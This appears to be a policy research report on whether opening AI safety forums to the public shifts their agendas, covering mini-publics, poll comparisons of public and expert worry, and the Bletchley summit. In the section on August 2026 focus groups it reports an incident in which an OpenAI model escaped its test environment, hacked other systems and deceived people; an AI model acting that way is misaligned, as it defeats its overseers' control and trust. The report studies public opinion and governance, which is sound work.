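# Does broad public participation change what AI safety governance forums decide?

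## What makes a forum open, and what would show that openness changed its decisions?

In this report, a forum is any meeting or process that produces declarations, commitments or recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) safety policy, whether the participants are heads of government or forty residents of one city. Examples include the international AI summits that governments have attended since 2023. The first was at Bletchley Park in England, the latest was in New Delhi in February 2026, and the next will be in Geneva in 2027. Another example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations has started.

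Forums differ in whom they let in. Some admit only invited scientists, officials and company representatives. Others open an exhibition to thousands of visitors, take votes online, or put the question to citizens chosen by lot. Davies and three colleagues warn in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. Others worry that a broad public will focus on familiar problems, such as fraud or lost jobs, and that the danger of an AI catastrophe will drop off the agenda. Testing that worry requires defining "open" and "the agenda", because both terms can mean several things.

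### What a forum can spend its time on

Catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term harms are the damage AI already does or may soon do, such as job loss, bias, fraud, surveillance and harm to children. A forum that gives less attention to one does not necessarily give more to the other, because many governments come to AI forums seeking wider use of AI, more investment and more computing power at home. This adoption agenda is distinct from reducing either kind of harm.

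There can be serious reasons for opening a forum to broad participation. A speaker at a United Nations meeting pointed out that Africa attracted 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024, and that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. One panel at the New Delhi summit opened with the need to give all nations access to AI through shared computing power and data, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026).

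An invented example shows how leaving out adoption can mislead. Suppose a closed summit holds 40 sessions on catastrophic risk, 40 on near-term harms and 20 on adoption. Its successor admits the public and holds 10, 30 and 60 respectively. Near-term harms lose ten sessions and adoption gains 40. But someone who counts only the two kinds of harm sees the near-term share rise from a half to three quarters, and concludes that the public shifted the meeting towards everyday problems. Adoption has backers who don't need the public to make their case, including host governments looking for investors and companies looking for customers.

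Sessions rarely divide neatly into those about near-term harms and those about catastrophes. An AI-run cyberattack on a bank is a near-term harm, but one that shuts down a national power grid in winter is closer to a catastrophe. Anyone counting sessions of each kind therefore has to state where they drew the line.

### The formats

A closed expert convening is limited to scientists, officials and company representatives whom the host invites. It has no standard size and usually lasts a day or two. It produces a text that the participants negotiate or sign.

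An open expo is a public exhibition or festival attached to a summit, such as the one in New Delhi. The organisers decide how long it runs, and it may draw very large crowds, but it produces no written document. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, observed that the vast majority of people at public hearings and community meetings attend as spectators and never put forward a view of their own. This probably holds more strongly for an exhibition, since Fung had town halls in mind, where attendees at least have a chance to speak.

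In an online consultation, anyone can submit proposals or vote on them, typically over some weeks, and the output is a set of submissions or a ranked list. The problem is self-selection. Fung notes that people who turn up to events open to all tend to be wealthier and better educated than those who don't, or to have special interests or stronger views. A large turnout doesn't correct this, because even fifty thousand votes can all come from people who already cared about the subject.

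A mini-public avoids the problem by choosing its members by lottery. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, describe a randomly selected group that roughly matches the demographics of the wider population. The group learns about a question and discusses it at length before advising policymakers. The lottery commonly has two stages, which Česnulaitytė describes in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The organisers post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random addresses. They then draw a group from those who accept, matching it to the population on traits such as age and sex. By October 2023 the OECD's database held 733 such processes, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*.

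Two kinds of mini-public matter most here. A citizens' assembly meets over several days or weekends and writes joint recommendations. In Česnulaitytė's data, the average assembly had 90 members, who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. They heard from experts and affected groups, weighed the options with trained facilitators, and voted on a detailed report, often accompanied by a minority report. These averages come from only six assemblies, and much smaller and shorter events now use the name too. Česnulaitytė reclassified five self-described assemblies as citizens' juries, which average 34 people and about four days.

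A deliberative poll produces percentages from before and after deliberation, not a joint text. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. Česnulaitytė reports an average of 226 participants and 1.6 days. In a 2009 poll across the European Union, for instance, the share who wanted everything possible done against climate change, even at a cost to the economy, rose from 49% to 61%. Such figures describe the sample's considered opinion, but nobody has had to draft or defend a law to produce them.

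### What a small panel can miss

A lottery only partly removes self-selection, and it introduces chance. Suppose 5% of a population is concerned that AI might escape human control. A randomly drawn person lacks this concern with probability 0.95, so all *n* members of a randomly drawn panel lack it with probability 0.95 to the power *n*.

| Group | People | Expected holders of the concern | Chance of none |
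|---|---|---|---|
| Very small panel | 12 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Average citizens' jury | 34 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Larger panel | 40 | 2 | 13% |
| Average citizens' assembly | 90 | 4.5 | 1% |
| Large assembly | 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Average deliberative poll | 226 | 11.3 | under 0.01% |

If 5% of the public holds a concern, more than half of all panels of 12 would by chance include nobody who holds it, so a panel's failure to raise the subject is almost no evidence about whether the public cares. The same applies to any very small group, including the People's Panel on AI, which sat alongside the Bletchley Park summit. About 12% of panels of 12 would include two or more people with the concern, which would make a 5% view look like the view of one person in six or more.

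The formula overstates a real panel's chance of including someone who holds the concern, because it assumes that everyone invited accepts. Matching on age and sex does not correct for differences in attitude between people who accept and people who decline. If 5% of the population holds the concern but only 2.5% of those who accept do, a panel of 40 has a 36% chance of missing it instead of 13%. Large assemblies also do much of their work at small tables or in topic groups. A table of eight has a 66% chance of including nobody from the 5%, even when the whole assembly almost certainly includes someone. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) cites a related problem at Climate Assembly UK, where a broad remit split the discussion among small groups and officials then doubted how representative the results were.

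A panel can also discuss a concern that none of its members had when they joined, if a speaker or briefing paper introduces it. For a subject as unfamiliar as loss of control over AI, this outside input may well matter more than the random selection of members, and it depends on who picks the speakers.

### Open in what sense?

The convener is the body that pays for the process and chooses its question, briefing material and speakers. "Open" can refer to who may attend, who chooses the question, or who must answer for the result, and a forum can easily be open in one of these ways and closed in the others.

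Attendance is the form of openness that is easiest to see and advertise. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held an AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva as part of a larger summit. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, count more than ten thousand stakeholders there from around 170 countries. The two of them, an Emirati regulator and a French envoy, wrote the summary of the event. An expo may be open only in this sense, with anyone free to walk in but no visitor helping to shape the programme or the declaration. Wider attendance can also mean either admitting a hundred more governments or admitting ten thousand members of the public. These are different reforms, and the first could well strengthen the agenda of AI adoption without including any ordinary citizens.

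Officials often choose the question even when citizens do the deliberating. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, studied a panel of 40 Brussels residents who spent four days on the region's transport in 2017. The transport administration and its consultants had already decided the sections of the new mobility plan, after meetings with interest groups and an online platform for ideas. Other designs give citizens more say over the topic. The Dutch G1000, in Česnulaitytė's account, begins with a day that has no set agenda, and a permanent citizens' body in the German-speaking part of Belgium has a mandate to choose topics and start panels on them. For AI, letting citizens choose the question may be the most important kind of openness, because a panel asked how schools should use chatbots will not recommend a treaty on human extinction, even if its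 members are worried about extinction.

Answering for the result means that someone with authority must respond publicly to participants' recommendations. Fung writes that officials at most public hearings commit only to receiving testimony and considering it later. A few bodies share power with officials or hold it outright. Uptake, the extent to which those in authority act on recommendations, seems to follow this third sense more closely than the first. In *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, Pfeffer and Newig compared six assemblies and found the most impact where leaders had treated the assembly as a partner in governing. The others had only an advisory role.

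A citizens' assembly that admits only the 90 or so people drawn by lot can therefore be more open than a festival with a hundred thousand visitors. Anyone testing the effects of greater openness must first specify what "more open" means.

### Showing that openness made the difference

Suppose a citizens' panel asks for rules on AI and children, and six months later a summit declaration includes a paragraph on the subject. Crediting the panel requires showing that the text or agenda changed after the panel spoke, that there was a route from the participants to the text, and that the negotiators would otherwise have written something different.

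The route from a panel's proposals to a decision is sometimes easy to trace. In Brussels, the 40 residents adopted their resolution in November 2017. A parliamentary committee turned it into a parliamentary resolution, which the regional parliament ratified in May 2018. The administration and its consultants then worked that into the mobility plan, and the government approved a first version in April 2019. Ideas could be dropped or changed at each step. At a summit, the equivalent evidence would be a delegate who proposed the panel's wording, or successive drafts that show when a sentence was added.

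Comparing a decision with what would have happened without public participation is much harder, and most research skips it. Researchers usually check whether later policy documents match the recommendations, as 105 of 131 studies did in a review cited by Pfeffer. Vrydagh objects that a match is a correlation, since lobbyists, party negotiations or the minister's own prior wishes could have produced the same sentence. Politicians can also pick out the recommendations they already agreed with.

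Pfeffer's alternative takes each recommendation through four steps:

1. *Novelty.* Did existing decisions already contain the proposal in full? If so, it had no impact.
2. *Change.* Did later decisions move towards the proposal? If not, again no impact.
3. *Counterfactual.* What would the authorities have decided without the process? Planning documents from before it, and interviews with the officials involved, supply the estimate.
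4. *Impact.* The difference between the actual decision and that estimate is the effect.

The third step depends on testimony, and some testimony is stronger evidence than other testimony. Pfeffer weighs evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the process had an impact, divided by the probability of finding it if the process had none. Politicians praise citizens' panels whether or not they listen to them, so praise has a ratio close to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a recommendation mattered. Praise with a ratio of 1.1 raises that chance to about 11%. If a ministry official instead says that the measure had been abandoned until the assembly revived it, and that statement has a ratio of 20, the chance rises from 10% to about 69%.

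The step-by-step test can also miss real effects. Berlin's climate assembly endorsed an existing plan to stop extending a motorway. The documents before and after show nothing new, but Pfeffer counts this as impact because the plan would otherwise have been abandoned. To avoid missing such cases, the researchers first ask every expert an open question about whether any proposal made a difference. Similarly, a public panel on AI could have a large effect without changing a declaration's text if it kept in a reference to catastrophic risk that the host wanted to drop.

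An OECD study that Pfeffer cites found that in 76% of 55 deliberative processes, more than half of the recommendations were implemented. Pfeffer's own team applied the stricter test to 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. They found substantial impact in one assembly, minimal impact in two and none in three. The two studies cover different processes, so the difference in method does not explain the whole gap. But about four in ten of the recommendations without impact failed because they added little to existing or planned policy, and a comparison of texts could easily count those as successes. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* reports that only a small share of the Berlin assembly's proposals influenced policy.

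Vrydagh distinguishes public input that enriches a plan or adds a new idea from input that makes authorities reverse course or abandon a plan. If the public pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, as some fear, that would be a case of the last two, and Pfeffer found no evidence of either among the 488 recommendations. Those recommendations came from climate assemblies, so the finding may not carry over to AI summits. Pfeffer also counts only collective decisions, so a process that merely got officials talking about a new problem counts as "no impact". Researchers interested in agendas therefore have to measure them separately, by counting sessions or paragraphs, and then ask the same questions about cause.

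Comparing AI summits with one another is even harder. There have been only a few, and each new host chose both the guest list and the agenda, in a different year and political climate. If one summit is both more open and less concerned with catastrophe than the last, the host's priorities could explain both changes. It is more useful to compare what the host of each summit had announced and drafted before the public took part with what the final text contained.

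## Are members of the public less worried about AI catastrophe than experts are?

People who fear that broad participation will push catastrophic risk off a forum's agenda assume that the public worries less about AI catastrophe than the experts who would otherwise make up the forum. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared how laypeople and experts judge dangerous technologies. Some of their findings suggest that the public is likely to worry more than experts do, and others suggest the opposite.

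### Why the public might worry more

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of laypeople and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first. The risk assessors put it twentieth, below bicycles and swimming.

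The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. The students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all 30 items for an ordinary year. Their estimate for an exceptionally bad year was about a hundred times higher, and the thought of such a year seems to have driven their ranking of nuclear power.

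Slovic widened the analysis to 81 hazards in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He found that laypeople's reactions depended most on a group of qualities he called dread: lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. Another group included being new, hard to observe and slow to show effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly laypeople wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings had little to do with any of these qualities.

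An AI that escapes human control would score high on almost all the traits that Slovic found make laypeople fear a hazard, so his work predicts that they will worry about it more than experts do. But this prediction is weaker than it looks, because risk assessors ranked nuclear power low on the basis of death statistics. No such statistics exist for AI catastrophe, so AI researchers, like laypeople, have to imagine how bad a disaster could be.

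### Why the public might worry less

Scope neglect is the tendency for concern to stay about the same as the number of victims grows. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Under a quarter thought that the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%. The majority's view makes sense if only people alive now count, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second. But it leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and their loss is a large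 part of why some experts treat extinction as a separate category.

Distance in time also reduces concern. Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) surveyed 3,000 American households about programmes that would save lives at different dates. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in a century. So people who think an AI catastrophe is decades away may care about it much less than people who expect it within five years.

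Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching what came up. The second group saw the large loss rarely or never in their short runs of trials, so they treated it as less likely than it was. Many people have seen AI write a school essay or know someone who fears for their job, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

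Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list other barriers specific to extinction messages, including a reluctance to think about death and a tendency to underestimate compounding growth. They also argue that people can't connect extinction to their own lives. Several of them work for organisations that study or campaign on AI policy, and they were looking for messages that mobilise people.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Slovic's respondents saw a list of hazards that included nuclear power. Someone asked what worries them about AI has to think of a hazard themselves, and will first think of whatever they have seen or heard about recently. If that is right, the public should seem very worried about catastrophe when a pollster names it and much less worried when the question is open-ended.

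### Putting the same questions to experts and the public

In 2024, the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

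The gap between the public and experts varied by harm. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. The public also worried more about losing human connection, by 57% to 37%. But the experts worried slightly more about inaccurate information from AI, by 70% to 66%, and 55% of each group was highly concerned about bias. Pew's comparison shows that the public is more worried about AI in general, but it doesn't show which group worries more about catastrophe, because the list of harms did not include extinction or loss of human control.

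Experts' optimism about AI's benefits may explain part of the gap. Among experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to judge its risks to be small. If the same holds for AI, many experts rate its risks lower partly because they expect to benefit from it.

The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. McClain and colleagues surveyed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from engineering to business and ethics, and the results describe only those who replied. The host of a closed expert meeting chooses the guests rather than drawing them at random from such people. The share who are worried will be far above Pew's 15% if the host invites researchers known for their warnings, and may be lower if most guests are company representatives.

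The best-known expert estimates of catastrophic risk come from a 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes. In the survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

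The researchers' estimates are hard to compare with public opinion because the researchers gave probabilities, while voters chose a word. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. If "likely" means at least 50%, the researchers' mean of 16.2% implies that at most about a third of them agreed with those voters. The true share could be far smaller, and the averages alone can't show whether it was above or below 27%.

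Experts are also divided on whether to prioritise catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice the share expected by chance. The five-year horizon may have lowered the figures for risks that experts expect later. But one respondent to another expert survey, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), considered unethical corporations a more pressing current risk than an evil AI that destroys humanity.

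In March 2026, the pollster YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Of all respondents, 41% were concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. The question did not mention AI, and many technology workers have never built an AI system, but the results show no sign of a large gap between the two groups.

### Naming a worry and agreeing with one

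The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People mean different things by concern depending on how pollsters ask about it.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked them to rate the risks of AI for society. The 57% who rated the risks high then explained why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human skills and connections. False or unreliable information was mentioned by 18%, people's ability to control AI by 17%, and crime and other misuse by 11%. The group that mentioned control makes up about 10% of all adults surveyed. This probably overstates concern about catastrophe, because the category includes people who only think that regulation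 will come too slowly.

Members of the public also readily mention job losses. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI was that people, including him, would lose work. He could already picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the nearby interstate. In a Gallup survey (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

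The figures change sharply when a pollster mentions survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Also in September, the research centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults about what the government should prioritise. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that large majorities in both parties supported keeping AI under human control, and that about eight in ten of all adults called this extremely or very important.

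| What the pollster asked Americans | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you rate the risks of AI as high? (own words, Kennedy and colleagues) | June 2025 | about 10% of adults mention control of AI |
| Which two issues matter most to you? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 6% include AI |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% say yes |
| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? (YouGov) | March 2026 | 41% are |
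| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | 73% are |
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? (Labow) | September 2026 | about 80% say extremely or very |

The questions differ in more than one way. People can more easily say they are "somewhat concerned" that something "could" happen than say it is likely, and almost nobody objects to human control. News events also affected the results, since the September polls followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But the overall pattern matches what the psychology would suggest. People rarely raise catastrophe themselves, but most express concern when someone else raises it.

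Jain's poll is especially informative because the same voters answered both questions. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two, and the difference may be due only to rounding. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated AI as a leading political issue.

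Some of these beliefs may not be firm. In October 2025 YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Most thought that AI would destroy humanity one day, as Android Central reported, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least one respondent in ten must have given both answers. Many people had probably not thought about either question before and agreed with whatever sounded plausible. The two answers can be reconciled, since a fairly stupid system with access to weapons could do enormous damage, but this seems a less likely explanation.

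People also worry about dangers other than AI. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to select up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Misuse can also be catastrophic, for instance if someone uses AI to design a pathogen. A panel that spent its time on misuse could therefore still be addressing catastrophe, though it might neglect loss of control.

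Nearly all of this evidence is American. The summits have taken place in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and opinion in those countries could differ a lot.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who want forums to concentrate on present harms have long complained that talk of extinction is a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. All then rated how much various dangers concerned them.

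The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whatever they had read. Even if each experiment had split its participants among four groups, each group would have had about 900 people, which is probably enough to detect a fall of seven percentage points in concern about immediate harms.

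Hoes dismissed the existential threat as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the result, on the grounds that any bias she had would have pushed her towards finding that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Hoes was more cautious in a press release from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

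The experiments are better evidence about readers than about forums. A participant can give every danger the highest rating, but a forum's agenda has a fixed number of sessions, so each session on extinction leaves one fewer for other topics such as fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

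Hoes and Gilardi's main finding is that talk of catastrophe does not displace concern about familiar harms. Critics of open forums fear the reverse, that talk of familiar harms will displace concern about catastrophe. That needs its own test, though it would be natural to expect no displacement there either.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI. The audience spent about an hour on the subject, whereas a reader of headlines spends a few seconds. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for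 another 13.

Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) did not change their answer, 29 moved to a higher range and six moved to a lower one.

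| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if unfamiliarity keeps concern low and an explanation makes the subject more familiar. But the 60% figure represents nine of 15 people, so the true share among similar newcomers could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The downward movement among experts comes from two people.

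The audience was also self-selected, and people who expected to disagree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably didn't attend. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed.

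Soares co-wrote the study, was the main speaker and had a book to promote. His co-author, Kestin, was the moderator. There was no comparison group that heard a different speaker or no speaker, and after an hour of argument, attendees may have felt that they were expected to give a higher answer, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their study shows that people who are willing to listen can become more worried in an evening, but it can't show that a balanced discussion would have the same effect on people chosen by lot. Deliberative polls on AI could test that.

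### What campaigners found in August 2026

Organisations that want stronger AI rules have commissioned or run research on what persuades people. This research tends to be less careful than academic work, but it does test how concern about everyday harms can lead to concern about catastrophe.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen to a script. In the July round, they heard about catastrophic risk through warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

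For the August round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as far-fetched. The script that worked best covered current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children first, then the incident, and then catastrophe.

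This is close to what Hertwig's experiments would suggest. Warnings about an event nobody has seen are easy to ignore, and a concrete case supplies some of the missing experience. This also suggests that everyday concerns can prepare people to think about catastrophe instead of competing with it for attention. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that concern rises when messages start from nearby harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health.

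None of this is a measurement. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. The August script also changed in other ways, for instance by including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the difference in reactions. Finally, the groups were reacting to a script written to persuade them, which is not deliberation.

In the July round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, a result that may matter more for policy than the others from that round. The measures ranged from government testing of AI systems to a switch for turning them off in a crisis. Someone who doesn't worry about catastrophe can still want an off switch because they distrust technology companies.

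### From opinions to decisions

The polls give little reason to think that a broad public would be indifferent to catastrophe. They suggest that the convener's opening question could decide how often the subject comes up, so a convener could truthfully report either low or high public concern. In a panel of 40 people who think exactly like the Americans in these polls, about four would mention control of AI if the facilitator asked what worries them about it. If the facilitator asked whether AI might threaten human survival, 29 would say that they are concerned.

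Age, sex and similar traits are weak predictors of how much someone worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, compared how people rated 16 concerns about AI and found that its statistical model, built largely on demographics, explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. Political alignment had no significant effect, but that may be changing in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives there worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A panel that balanced age and sex but included too many liberals would now overstate public concern.

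Polls are also poor guides to priorities, because respondents can call everything important. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. That result doesn't help negotiators choose between the two if a declaration has room for only one. The support for human control is also vague, since it could mean support for a treaty that limits the most powerful systems or for a rule that a person must review every refused loan.

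Negotiators gain more from people agreeing on a measure than from people sharing a fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. If people support such standards for different reasons, participants in an open forum might talk mostly about jobs and children and still recommend the safeguards that experts want because of catastrophic risk. Counting the sessions on each subject would then show a large change even though the forum's decisions had hardly changed.

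Public opinion also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Ortutay and Sanders reported the following week that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

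## What do closed expert meetings on AI agree on, and what do they leave out?

Ministers and the heads of AI companies, who can act on AI risk directly, have done much of their international negotiating in meetings closed to the public. These include the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and its successor in Seoul in May 2024. Scientists have also held closed meetings, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, and a 2025 conference in Singapore. All of these meetings produced texts on how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Critics of Bletchley said it neglected the harm AI already does and excluded the people who suffer it.

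### How Britain set the agenda at Bletchley

The British government published its objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023, two months before the event. They centred on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two dangers as the main subject: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and national governments.

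Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented the prime minister in preparations for the AI Safety Summit, wrote on social media that the only companies invited would be those "building the most powerful models". He said this was because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

The UK government eventually listed 120 attending governments and organisations besides the hosts. Of these, 46 were academic or civil society bodies, 40 were companies or industry groups, 27 were governments and seven were international organisations. None was a trade union. The "academic or civil society" category was loose, since it included a British public research agency that Clifford chaired. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 companies and industry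 groups had their headquarters in the United States.

Sources differ on how many people came. The government had planned for around 100. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, recalled just over 100 in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives about 150 over the two days, and the Atlantic Council (2025) gives more than 150. The higher figures fit the guest list of 120 bodies better, since an attendance of 100 would mean that some bodies shared a delegate or stayed away.

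On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also called fairness, privacy, human rights and the reduction of bias critically important. But their agenda for future work covered only frontier risk. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of it and develop national policies to deal with it.

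The discussions that day went further than the Declaration. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule out such a risk from future ones. Restricting or even pausing some aspects of frontier development might be suitable, according to the same notes. Other participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The Declaration contains none of these measures, and the participants agreed to return to the more ambitious ideas at later summits.

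### Smaller groups and firmer promises

The second day had a separate invitation list. A week later, Clifford described the session to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Nine companies met the governments of the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. They agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to leave China out of this session because the session involved close security cooperation and because Chinese and Western AI companies served different markets.

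Chinese ministers joined a parallel session where all 28 countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations later oversaw the report, according to the UK government (2024).

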